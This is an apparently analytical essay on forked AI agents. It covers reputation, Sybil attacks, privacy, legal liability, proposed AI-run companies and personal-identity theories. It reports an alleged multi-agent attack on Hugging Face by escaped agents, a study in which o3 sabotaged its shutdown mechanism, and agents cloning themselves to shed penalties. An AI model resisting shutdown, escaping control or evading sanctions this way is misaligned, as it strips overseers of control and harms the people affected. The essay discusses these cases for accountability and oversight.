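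Suppose an agent could gain 30 units by taking a delivery without paying and then returning under a new name. A supplier could deter this by denying every new agent a discount of 4 units on each of its first eight orders. Starting again would then cost the agent 32 units, more than the 30 it gained by cheating. But every honest newcomer would also lose 32 units, and a fork that runs for only an afternoon might never place enough orders to get the discount.

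An operator who can create names freely can also pose as many separate agents. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is practically always possible unless a central authority vouches for each identity. A firm could create fifty forks and have them all review A favorably. A supplier that knew they were forks of one agent could count their reviews as one.

The supplier could also keep one shared record for P and all its descendants. New forks wouldn't need probation, and deleting B wouldn't delete the complaint against it. However, A would be trusted less because of B's mistakes, even if B had only fallen for a misleading email. New firms would still have to earn trust, while established ones could create as many trusted agents as they liked.

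A shared record also fails if the firm registers B as an unrelated new agent. Attaching the main record to the firm therefore seems better, since registering a new company is slower and more expensive than renaming a program. Suppliers could also keep a separate record for each agent setup, so one faulty version doesn't count equally against all the firm's agents.

### The privacy cost of tracing everything

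A full record of P's work would reveal what the firm buys, what it pays, who its customers are, and what its employees ask for. If P used the same identifier everywhere, two suppliers could match their records of it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could also use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

Chan and colleagues suggest showing different parts of an ID to different parties, for example by giving the user's identity only to government authorities. They acknowledge that it may be hard to stop a recipient from passing the information on. Beyer's draft also avoids global identifiers, which would let others follow an agent from one service to the next.

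The firm could use a different identifier with each supplier and keep the list that links them private. Its record also needs only a reference to the customer's file, so the firm could delete the file later without losing the entry that shows where P sent it.

But separate identifiers make it easier to hide a bad reputation, because a supplier that B cheated couldn't warn the next one. Friedman and Resnick suggested a compromise in which an intermediary gives each participant a single pseudonym per community, which the participant can't replace and the intermediary can't link to the participant's real identity. A bad record would then follow the participant within one marketplace but not into others. With forks, the intermediary should probably give the pseudonym to the firm, because otherwise the firm could get another one by copying an agent. The firm's private record would still show whether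 A or B had placed a particular order.

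## Who answers for harm done before and after a fork

The firm's records can show that P emailed the customer's file to the wrong address, but the customer can't sue P. As of December 2026, an AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't own money or appear in court. O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that it also has no legal duties to break. The customer has to claim against a person or company, such as the firm that used P, a business that supplied P as a service, or the developer of the software or model.

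### Agents and subagents in law

Under the rule of respondeat superior, an employer is generally liable when an employee harms someone while doing their job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The employee is liable too. In agency law, an agent can appoint a subagent to do part of a principal's work. If the principal allowed the appointment, the subagent acts for both the agent and the principal, and the agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

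If P and B were people, B would be P's subagent only if P had brought B in to help with P's own work. Here the firm ordered the fork, so B would be more like a second employee.

These rules don't fit software neatly, though. O'Keefe notes that respondeat superior applies only if the employee committed a tort, a wrong the victim can sue over, and an agent without legal duties can't commit one. A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. O'Keefe expects this comparison to work less well as agents do things that humans can't, such as copying themselves and predicting what the copies are thinking. O'Keefe would rather give agents legal duties, though not necessarily rights. Courts could then develop rules for when several instances count as one actor.

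The customer can avoid this problem by suing the firm for its own carelessness. California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause by managing their property without ordinary care, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Letting P send customer files without any check on the address might well count as a lack of ordinary care.

### Two mistakes under California law

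The firm can't reply that P acted on its own. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), in effect since January 2026, rules out that defense for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. The firm can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

The fork doesn't change who is liable for P's mistake. The firm was using P at eleven, and it remains liable after retiring P at noon. When a company divides, its creditors need a rule for deciding which successor owes them money. No such rule is needed here, because the firm itself didn't divide.

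Suppose that at four o'clock B alone sends a second customer's file to the wrong address. The firm was using B, so this customer also claims against the firm, and may not need to know that A exists.

The fork can still affect how strong the second claim is. The firm discovered P's mistake at three and knew that B had the same instructions and memories. If it left B's access to files and mail unchanged, it can hardly argue that B's mistake an hour later was unforeseeable. If it hadn't known about P's mistake, it would have a better defense.

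The fork can also affect what has to be proved. If the customer argues that the firm should have checked every outgoing address, it doesn't matter which agent sent the file. But if the argument is that the firm ignored a warning about B in particular, somebody has to show that B sent the file, which requires a reliable log.

Liability also depends on who ordered the copying. If a vendor's software forked P automatically without notifying the firm, the firm can ask the court to put part of the blame on the vendor. If an intruder stole a copy of P and ran it, the firm could argue that it never used that copy, and the customer would have to show that the firm had failed to secure P. But if P forked itself while doing the firm's work, the firm can't escape liability just because no human decided to fork it.

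Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office predicted in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) that the law would hold up as AI develops. In a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan argues that it already falls short when agents from different companies work together. If one company's agent passes work to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's agent, the law stops all three companies from blaming the AI but doesn't divide the liability between them. Srinivasan wants a record of every handoff, a verifiable identity for each agent, and a rule for sharing the cost. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise.

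One firm runs both A and B, so dividing the liability is easier. Srinivasan's problem arises if B hands the customer's file to another company's agent, which then sends it to the wrong place.

### The new European rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It counts software as a product and, in its introduction, counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It applies to products that companies first supply or put into service in the EU after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

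Forking older software after that date probably wouldn't bring it under the new rules, because nobody would be supplying a new product. But the directive doesn't mention copies, so a court may have to decide.

The new rules wouldn't help much with P's mistake anyway. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. They can't claim for property used exclusively for work or for data used for work. Sending a file to a stranger neither destroys nor corrupts it. A private customer might have a better claim under data protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

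A fork could matter if, for example, the firm turns B into an agent that tidies customers' home computers, and B deletes somebody's family photos. If the developer's risk assessment didn't foresee this use and the change makes B more dangerous, the firm may count as B's manufacturer because it has substantially modified the product, but that wouldn't make it A's manufacturer. The firm could still avoid liability as B's modifier by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't changed, such as the model.

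The original developer may still be liable for harm caused by what B learned after the fork. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. A developer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. This defense fails if the defect is in software the developer still controls, or results from the developer's failure to provide a safety update.

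The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. If the customer's claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that a defect is likely. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the customer can claim the full amount from any of them.

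### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, in a case that tests how far a company must answer for many agents at once. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents coordinated the attack over about two and a half days. It calls the attack "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", and its opening summary doesn't divide responsibility among the agents.

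METR had to search tens of thousands of messages and files to work out which agent had done what. California may not need that detail, because its case is about decisions people made before and during the attack. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

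According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. If other labs had the same problem, the attack might seem harder to avoid, but that would also suggest that OpenAI could have foreseen it.

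California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The penalty could depend on the number of agents. If a court treated the attack as one violation, each responsible defendant's penalty would be $2,500, but if it counted each of the roughly 700 agents that took part, the penalty would be $1.75 million. The court might instead count misleading statements to customers, in which case the number of agents wouldn't matter.

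### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026) call the link between an AI's action and a responsible human "thin identity". The lawsuit against OpenAI and the claims against the firm require only thin identity. "Thick identity" means identifying the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with reasonably coherent goals, so that the law can give it a reason to behave.

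They argue that holding humans liable won't always be enough. The person behind an agent may be abroad, dead, impossible to find, or unable to pay. Even a careful owner often can't predict what an agent will do, and watching every step would defeat the purpose of using one. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. It may be right to punish Walmart if a manager ordered the killing or could have prevented it, but the law also needs to deter the employee, who knows what they are planning and can choose not to do it.

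Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent can be deterred without feeling fear or pain, as long as it pursues goals and changes its plans when a penalty makes an action worse for those goals. But the penalty must reach the right agent. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna may confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

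By this test, A and B could count as either. If both want the firm's orders to go well and don't care which one places them, penalizing A alone may achieve little. If each wants to place the orders itself, they are rivals with the same memories. Their shared history doesn't determine which case applies, and their goals may diverge during the afternoon.

### Companies run by AI agents

Because it's hard to look inside agents and count their goals, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would list its owners.

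An A-corp would act through a digital certificate. One AI manager would hold the main key and could give other agents tokens with narrower powers. A bank or supplier would check each token against the register. Any action taken with a valid token would count as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp couldn't argue that a junior agent had acted outside its job.

If the firm had set up an A-corp for purchasing, P could have held the key in the morning, and A and B could have had separate tokens after noon. Both customers would claim against the same A-corp, and neither would have to show whether A or B was really P. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. A court could make them pay more if they had underfunded the A-corp or used it to hide fraud, and they would remain liable for wrongs they ordered themselves.

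The A-corp is also supposed to produce thick identity without anyone having to define it. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp's assets would provide both. A manager that gave broad powers to an agent with different goals could lose those assets if the other agent spent them or a court took them as damages, so it would share control mainly with agents whose goals matched its own. Managers would still make mistakes, but A-corps whose agents worked against each other would tend to run out of money and close. Those that survived would behave more like single agents with consistent goals.

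Copying would then have a cost, because a new fork would bring no assets and whatever the manager let it spend would come out of the same account.

This argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it with real A-corps. Arbel and colleagues have built a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but it supports only the argument's first step. An A-corp with very consistent goals could still profit from harm that courts rarely detect. If an A-corp caused more damage than it could pay for, closing it afterwards wouldn't compensate the victims. Human owners could also weaken the incentives. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that owners who dislike how the AI uses the money might withdraw it and shut the A-corp down.

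They also respond to the charge that they treat software as human, saying that their claims are only about behavior. Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it had enough resources to do serious damage. They reply that courts could see and seize an A-corp's assets, that a legal way to earn money makes breaking the rules less attractive, and that other A-corps would want to protect the system they trade in. They answer the concern that A-corps might come to own much of the economy by saying that governments could tax them and redistribute the money, and that the likely alternative is a few AI companies collecting the gains.

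The last reply assumes that voters and governments will keep control over very rich A-corps, which the critics doubt. In May 2026 Argentina's government proposed a law allowing companies run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by the same three scholars, replies that agents are entering these systems anyway and that registered companies would be easier to control. But it criticizes the Argentine bill for leaving out the register, keys and disclosure of owners. Without these, a victim might be unable to tell which company to sue.

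### The case for human duties only

Some legal scholars think the law should deal only with the humans and companies behind AI agents. As Arbel and colleagues summarize the debate, Jack Balkin argues that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings, because AI agents have neither under the law. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl think existing technology and business practices already restrain agents considerably, and want responsibility to stay with people and the firms that deploy them. Lynn LoPucki would go further and ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime.

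For P, A and B, human responsibility seems sufficient. The customers know which firm to sue, and the firm can pay. It can also change its agents' instructions or stop them, and a penalty gives it a reason to do so. An A-corp would be more useful when an agent keeps running after its owner has stopped supervising it, or when the owner can't be found, but such an agent may also be the least likely to register. The law could make registration compulsory and require businesses to check it, as Arbel and colleagues propose, but much of the effect would then come from the checks.

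### Correcting agents that share a fault

Compensating the customers doesn't prevent another file from going astray. To prevent that, the firm has to find out where the fault came from, because other agents may have the same fault.

Suppose the firm had also forked P at ten, an hour before the mistake, to create another agent, D. D has never misdirected a file and has no record of P doing so. But if P's instructions say to use the first matching name in the address book, D has the same instructions and could make the same mistake. If the cause was instead a wrong address that P saved at 10:30, A and B inherited it but D didn't.

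| Source of the fault | Agents that have it | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every agent using that model, including other firms' agents | The model, or the choice of model |
| Instructions or tools | Every agent with that version, including D | The shared version and every copy of it |
| An entry P saved at 10:30 | A, B, and copies of P saved after 10:30 | The entry, wherever it appears |
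| Something B read after noon | B, its later forks, and any agent that has received B's memory | B's memory and anything B passed on |

The firm could use forks to find the cause. In a sandbox that can't send real mail, it could ask copies of A, B and D, and a new agent that has only P's model and instructions, to send the same file. It should repeat the test many times, because a model doesn't always respond the same way. If only B's copies fail, the cause is probably something B picked up after noon. If A's and B's copies fail but the others don't, they probably inherited the problem from P's memory. If all of them fail, the firm can change the instructions and then the model to see which makes a difference.

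Harm may come from both an input that only one fork received and the model they share. For example, B might believe a misleading email because the shared model makes both agents too trusting. Deleting the email would fix B for now, but A would be just as easy to fool with a similar one.

Until the firm knows the cause, it should stop all the agents, including D, from sending customer files. They could probably continue comparing prices. Suspending only B would not be enough if the instructions are at fault, and shutting down every descendant of P would be unnecessary if the problem began with an email that only B read. The firm should also stop making new forks from the affected versions and mark saved copies so that nobody restores the fault.

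Revoking a credential is quick but doesn't correct anything. If A and B have separate tokens, revoking B's works well as long as only B has the fault. If A has it too, the firm still has an agent that can make the same mistake.

Retraining, by contrast, usually can't be confined to one fork. A and B use the same weights, so a developer that retrains the model changes both, along with other customers' agents when they switch to the new version. Agents that stay on the old version keep the fault. If the fault is in B's memory, retraining would be slow and might change behavior that was fine in every other agent.

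Arbel and colleagues suggest training whole A-corps, so that the unit trained is the one the law holds accountable. They point out that developers talk about aligning "Claude" without saying whether they mean the model, one version of it or one conversation. But if two A-corps use the same weights, training one would either change the other or require a separate model for each. It may be more practical to keep the model shared and correct each A-corp's instructions and permissions.

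An agent might also resist correction, perhaps depending on whether it treats copies as itself. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that this was their only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The prompt's more dramatic wording might also explain the increase, and o3 is now an old model. Still, the firm shouldn't rely on B to accept being shut down just because A will continue, and should keep the means of stopping B outside B's control.

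Before changing or stopping B, the firm should save a copy that can't run without approval. Investigators may need it to find the cause, and a court may ask for it. Whether A or B deserves blame for what P did is a separate question about personal identity. The firm has to correct any agent that is likely to repeat the mistake, even one like D that has never made it.

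## What theories of personal identity say each fork inherits

Philosophers have long argued about what makes somebody the same person as they were yesterday, partly because much seems to depend on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains that it seems fair to hold you responsible for something only if you are the person who did it. If that also applies to agents, a theory of identity should settle whether A or B made P's promise to the supplier, whether either is to blame for the misdirected file, and who is entitled to what others owed P, such as the supplier's refund of 10 units.

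These theories are about people. Applying them to P means assuming that an agent can make promises and deserve blame in its own right, which the law doesn't currently accept.

### Locke: remembering the action

John Locke wrote in 1694 that "person" is a forensic term that connects people with the actions they can answer for. On his view, you are the same person as whoever did the things you remember doing. He thought punishing you for something you couldn't remember doing would be no better than bringing you into existence already miserable.

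A and B both remember making the promise and sending the file. So both owe the payment, are to blame, and have a claim to the refund. But A and B can't both be identical with P, which is the fission puzzle.

Forgetting is a problem for Locke's view even without a fork. Thomas Reid imagined a boy who steals apples, grows up to be a brave officer, and ends up as a retired general. The officer remembers stealing the apples, and the general remembers being the officer but not the theft. On Locke's view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general isn't the boy. An AI agent could end up in the general's position in an afternoon if its harness summarized the conversation twice. Locke's view would then clear A of blame if a summary dropped the record of the email, or if somebody deleted it.

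### Parfit: continuity without identity

Locke's successors replaced direct memory with chains of overlapping connections, which include intentions, beliefs and character as well as memories. They also introduced "quasi-memory", which is like memory except that someone else may have had the original experience. B can have a quasi-memory of sending the file even if B didn't send it.

In Derek Parfit's version, a later person is you only if they alone are continuous with you in this way. A and B are both continuous with P, so neither is P. Parfit thought this hardly mattered, because what we care about in survival is the continuity, and P has that with both forks.

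Parfit also thought that commitments and deserved punishment could weaken as the connections did. Just after noon, A and B are about as closely connected to P as P would have been to itself, so both should inherit the promise and the blame at nearly full strength. After months of different work, they might inherit less. Parfit also considered the more extreme position that nobody deserves punishment because desert would require a deeper kind of identity that doesn't exist. In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, Pummer (2014) says he knows of nobody, including Parfit, who has given up on desert because of this argument.

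Another question is whether someone who has changed a great deal can release others from promises made to their earlier self. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give away the land he will inherit. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he makes his wife promise to hold him to the plan. When he changes his mind in middle age, she may feel that only the young man could release her from her promise. Similarly, a fork that had changed a great deal might have no right to waive the refund the supplier promised to P.

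Relying on continuity is a problem because continuity is so easy to copy. If an intruder stole a saved copy of P and started it, the resulting agent would be as continuous with P as A is, and would have as good a claim to the refund. Parfit's view also doesn't settle whether two forks that each inherit a promise to pay 30 owe 30 or 60 in total.

### Lewis and Sider: whole lives or single moments

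David Lewis thought that a person was the series of their stages from first to last. Two people can share some stages, as two roads can share a stretch. On this view, A and B both existed all morning, and "P" was a name for the pair. Each of them made the promise, sent the file and earned the refund. They were two agents from the start, so sharing those stages doesn't make them identical.

Lewis's view does mean that two agents sent one email. It also makes the number of agents at eleven depend on what the firm did at noon, since there would have been only one if the firm had cancelled the fork. Lewis answered that we can still count the two as one while they overlap, much as someone who crosses a stretch shared by two roads crosses only one road.

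Theodore Sider found overlapping persons implausible and proposed the stage view instead (Yildiz, 2019). On this view, a person is a single momentary stage, and "I made a promise this morning" is true if a suitably related earlier stage made one. There was therefore only one agent at eleven, and A and B can each truthfully say "I sent the file" without being the same agent.

In *Asymmetric Personal Identity*, Sider suggests that these relations needn't run both ways. In his example, Nighttime Mitty fights crime, and Daytime Mitty doesn't know that Nighttime Mitty exists. Sider judges that Nighttime Mitty was Daytime Mitty, but that Daytime Mitty won't be Nighttime Mitty. If forks can be like this, B could inherit blame for what P did without inheriting P's promises. B might be right to say "I sent the file", even though P's "I will pay" didn't refer to anything B would do.

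A critic of the stage view can object that the stage that sent the file is gone, so any punishment falls on a stage that didn't send it. Reid similarly objected to Locke that nobody could be responsible for their actions if the self changed from moment to moment. In *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015), Sebo replies that we can be responsible for an action we didn't perform, for example by being complicit in it. Sebo argues that we would therefore still be responsible for most of our past actions even if each agent lasted only a few seconds.

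### Nozick: the closest continuer

Under Robert Nozick's theory, at most one successor can be the original. As *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) describes the theory, a candidate may be the original if it continues the original, is close enough to it, and is clearly closer than any other candidate. If the closest candidates tie, the original has probably ceased to exist.

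What each fork inherits therefore depends on how the firm makes the forks. If A is P's old process, still running, and B is a new process built from P's log, A may be closer to P. In that case, A inherits the promise, the blame and the refund, and B inherits none of them. If the firm stops P and starts both forks from one snapshot, they are equally close to P, and neither inherits anything.

This lets P escape its debts by copying itself perfectly. A would owe the supplier 30 if B failed to start but nothing if B started, even though A itself would be the same in both cases. Nozick also thought that no single measure of closeness was correct, and that how each person weighted memory, body and other factors helped determine who they were. A creditor could hardly accept that, since a debtor might prefer a weighting that made it somebody new.

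### The same body

On the biological view, you are a human animal and continue for as long as the animal does. An AI agent isn't an organism, so the nearest equivalent is probably the running process. If P's process keeps running beside a copy, P retains the promise, the blame and the refund, and the copy is a new agent. If the firm stops P and starts two copies elsewhere, neither is P. Treating the model's weights as the body would be worse, because P would then be the same agent as every other agent that uses the model.

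Suppose you committed a crime, and surgeons then moved the thinking part of your brain into another body. The person who woke up would remember the crime and might look forward to escaping punishment. On the biological view that person would be innocent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hard to believe. David DeGrazia, who defends the view, replies that it causes few problems in the world as we know it, where minds don't change bodies. But agents move between computers, and moving P from a laptop to a desktop shouldn't cancel its promise.

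Other philosophers think identity is a further fact, such as having the same soul, that doesn't reduce to physical or psychological facts. On this view, one fork could be P while the other wasn't, but the firm might have no way of finding out which one was P.

### Schechtman: the story of a life

Marya Schechtman thinks we should often ask which actions and experiences belong to someone, rather than whether two people are the same person. Her answer is, roughly, the ones that person includes in an ongoing story of their own life. The story has to fit the facts, and the person must be able to explain it when asked.

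A and B could each tell a story that includes P's morning, and both would then inherit the promise, the blame and the claim to the refund. But if the firm told B that it was a copy made at noon to compare prices, B might begin its story at noon. B would then have no part in the promise or the mistake, and no claim to the refund.

That seems to let an agent choose what it answers for. Schechtman's requirement that the story fit the facts rules out obvious inventions, but it doesn't help much with a fork. To check whether "I sent the file" fits the facts about B, somebody must already know whether B is the agent that sent it.

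### Responsibility without identity

All these approaches assume that one relation underlies blame, promises and entitlements. In *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, Shoemaker (2007) challenges the usual assumptions about how identity bears on such matters, suggesting that different practical concerns may relate to it in very different ways.

In 2012 Shoemaker argued that responsibility doesn't require identity. You are responsible only for your own actions, but an action can be your own in the relevant sense even if you aren't numerically the same person who performed it. Ownership depends on how the action relates to your psychology, and the same action can relate to more than one person's psychology in that way. If P sent the file because it habitually picked the first matching name, and A and B both have that habit, both may own the mistake.

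This avoids having to decide which fork is P. But an account of owning actions doesn't show who must pay the supplier or who may collect the refund, so those questions would need separate answers.

### Does forking multiply blame?

If both forks can be fully to blame for one mistake, forking seems to create extra blame. Pummer explores this with a killer who sincerely repents and then, after an accident, divides into Lefty and Righty, as in the standard fission case. Suppose that wrongdoers deserve punishment even if they have reformed, and that the killer deserved twenty years in prison. The argument goes like this:

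1. If only Lefty had survived, Lefty would deserve twenty years.
2. Whether Righty also survives can't change what Lefty deserves.
3. So Lefty deserves twenty years even though Righty survived.
4. The same reasoning applies to Righty, so the total is now forty years.

Each further division doubles the total. After ten rounds, 1,024 people together deserve 20,480 years for one murder, although nobody has done anything else wrong.

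One way out is to deny that either survivor deserves punishment, because neither is identical with the killer. Pummer thinks this lets them off on a technicality. Lefty would have been the killer if Righty had died, and it's hard to believe that a murderer's guilt could depend on whether someone else survived. Another option, which Parfit raised, is to give each survivor ten years. But then Lefty's sentence is halved just because Righty happened to survive. Lewis's theory doesn't help much either, since it raises much the same problems.

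One could also accept the result and say that deserved punishment can grow without further wrongdoing when a person divides. Pummer finds this defensible but worries about merging. If two very similar people each deserve a punishment and then fuse, punishing the resulting person seems as good as punishing both. In the case of A and B, one penalty for the merged agent M would take the place of two, so the total punishment would depend on whether the firm imposed it before or after five o'clock.

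Some philosophers think there is no puzzle. *There’s No Need to Rethink Desert*, a reply to Pummer, argues that nobody believes Pummer's version of the principle of desert, and that a correct version leads to no contradiction. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* (2020) argues that any theory of identity that rules out fission has serious problems, especially with criminal punishment.

Debts are easier to handle than punishment. Punishing Lefty doesn't give Righty what Righty deserves, but if the forks are jointly liable, one payment of 30 settles the promise for both.

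### How people judge duplicates

Many philosophers take it as obvious that one person can't be in two places at once. Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, tested this in six online experiments with 656 people. In the first, 100 Americans read about Derek, who uses a teletransporter on Earth. Half read that one figure stepped out on Venus. The others read that two figures stepped out, one on Venus and one on Mars, leaving nobody on Earth.

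Of those who read about two figures, 70% said that Derek had hugged both his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. Only 56% placed him on both planets when asked where he was, so some people held this view less firmly than their first answers suggested. Results were similar in experiments where surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two bodies, where the figures spent a week apart, and where one gained weight while the other lost it. In each, between 73% and 80% said that Derek had done what both figures did.

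De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, doubted that people think of one person as two. They asked participants to imagine that scientists had copied them. When the original was still alive and the story didn't describe the copy's experience, 87% said that only the original was them and 13% said both were. Across the versions of the story, describing what it felt like to wake up as the copy raised the share who chose the copy from 6% to 33%.

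They also gave 269 people a version of Derek's story in which both figures were new. Of those asked who Derek was, 62% said both, compared with 57% of those asked who could get into bed with Derek's wife. De Freitas and Rips take this drop as a sign that people become more careful when they consider practical consequences, but the drop is small, and "both" was still the most common answer. Another test, in which 103 people tried to imagine being in two houses at once, supports their view better. Only 26% reported imagining two consciousnesses. The others imagined one that, for example, switched between the houses or saw them side by side.

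These results suggest that if P kept running beside a copy, most people would regard P as the original. If the firm replaced P with two copies, many would say that both were P.

Woike and colleagues asked 1,525 Americans about an accident that divides a person's features between two successors. In one study, participants divided $100,000 in compensation between the successors. The most common choice was an equal split, but the successor with the original's memories or personality tended to get more. In the other study, participants had to give an inheritance to just one successor. Having the memories multiplied a successor's odds of getting it by about 9.5, and having the personality by 3.7. The original's body and friends mattered much less, and possessions made no clear difference. People might therefore favor a fork with P's log over a new agent that had only P's accounts, but A and B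 both have the log.

For debts and punishment, the closest evidence comes from stories in which two people swap brains. In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) told 1,500 American adults about a man who cheated on his taxes and then swapped brains with someone. Asked who should go to prison, 41% chose only the person with the offender's brain and 11% chose only the person with his body. Asked who should pay the fine, 35% chose only the person with his brain and 26% only the person with his body. In a smaller study about a $2,000 debt, half of those who thought somebody still had to pay took all of it from the account linked to the debtor's old body. Lawyers, accountants and bank managers were more likely than other people to say the person with the debtor's old body should pay.

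People seem to tie prison sentences to the mind more closely than they tie debts, which fits Shoemaker's suggestion that different concerns depend on different relations. In another of their studies, 87% of participants said that a woman still had to repay a loan after a brain injury and transplant. Their answers didn't depend on whether she had lost her conscience or only forgotten how to swim, although they thought that losing her conscience changed her much more. None of these experiments tested who people think should repay a debt or serve a sentence after one person has become two.

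### The theories compared

The table applies each theory to A and B. A theory can determine which fork held P's permissions before noon, but not whether the firm still wants that fork to use them. "Own" memories are of things the fork itself did, while quasi-memories may be of things another agent did.

| Theory | Permissions | Promises by and to P | Memories of the morning | Responsibility for the file |
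|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | Both held them, if they remember | Both, if they remember | Both forks' own | Both, if they remember |
| Parfit | No answer | Both, perhaps less as they change; no answer on the total | Quasi-memories in both | Both, perhaps less as they change |
| Lewis | Both held them | Both | Both forks' own | Both |
| Stage view | Both held them | Both, unless identity is asymmetric | Both forks' own | Both |
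| Nozick, if A is closer | A held them | A | A's own; quasi-memories in B | A |
| Nozick, if A and B tie | Neither held them | Neither | Quasi-memories in both | Neither |
| Physical continuity, if A is P's old process | A held them | A | A's own; quasi-memories in B | A |
| Schechtman | No answer | Any fork whose story includes them | Own, if the fork's story includes them | Any fork whose story includes the mistake |
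| Shoemaker on ownership | No answer | No answer | No answer | Any fork that owns the action, possibly both |

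## Should the rules follow identity or convention?

None of the theories of identity determines how the firm should divide P's last 60 units between A and B. Rules for dividing them come from ledgers, contracts and statutes, which people wrote to prevent the trouble that copying would otherwise cause. A rule that works in practice can still punish the wrong agent, so even if the firm sets identity aside, its choice of rules must depend partly on the facts about A and B.

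### The case for identity

It is unfair to blame somebody for what a stranger did, even if a rule written in advance allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists compensation alongside moral responsibility among the concerns that seem to depend on identity, probably for a similar reason. Paying an unrelated agent doesn't compensate A for A's loss.

A fork is closely connected to its parent's conduct. Just after noon, B has P's aims, habits and unfinished plans, and remembers forming them. This connection doesn't depend on the firm's contracts, and no contract could create it for an unrelated agent.

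The facts also affect whether a sanction works. In *How to Count AIs*, if the twins Anna and Betty share their goals, Anna has another way to avoid a penalty: she can give Betty all her property, leaving a court nothing to seize from Anna. A legislature can't settle by law whether the twins share their goals.

Promises to AI systems raise the same problem. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown are a safety risk. Arbel and colleagues point out that the commitment can make an agent accept shutdown only if what Anthropic preserves shares the agent's goals. An agent that wants to finish a task itself may gain nothing from knowing that a copy will finish it, just as someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it.

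### The case for convention

A and B have equally good claims to be P, so a firm that waits to learn which one is P will never pay the supplier. The supplier can't examine the forks' psychology, and it needs to know who is liable for payment before it ships. The bank balance also doesn't depend on how similar the forks are.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) defends a general version of this position. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers to solve practical problems. Courts can arrest and sell a ship when its owners are out of reach, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, without anyone having to show that ships or rivers are conscious. A society can also confer these rights and responsibilities separately, so an agent could be open to sanctions without having a vote. On this view,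 asking whether B is really P is worthwhile only if the answer makes a practical difference.

Leibo and colleagues think conventions must also make it hard for AI agents to escape penalties. People can't easily change their bodies or relationships to escape one, but an agent might clone itself and obtain fresh credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", a business that shuts down to avoid its debts and starts again under another name. Their remedies include requiring a deposit for each registered identity.

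*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, treats an agent and all the agents acting under authority derived from it as one "collection". A responsible person's control must extend to every member, so nobody needs to work out which is the original.

Conventions can be badly chosen, though. Leibo and colleagues want sanctions to deter and reform agents, and cancelling an agent's registration does neither if the agent doesn't care about being registered. So conventions have to take some account of how agents work.

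### Four cases

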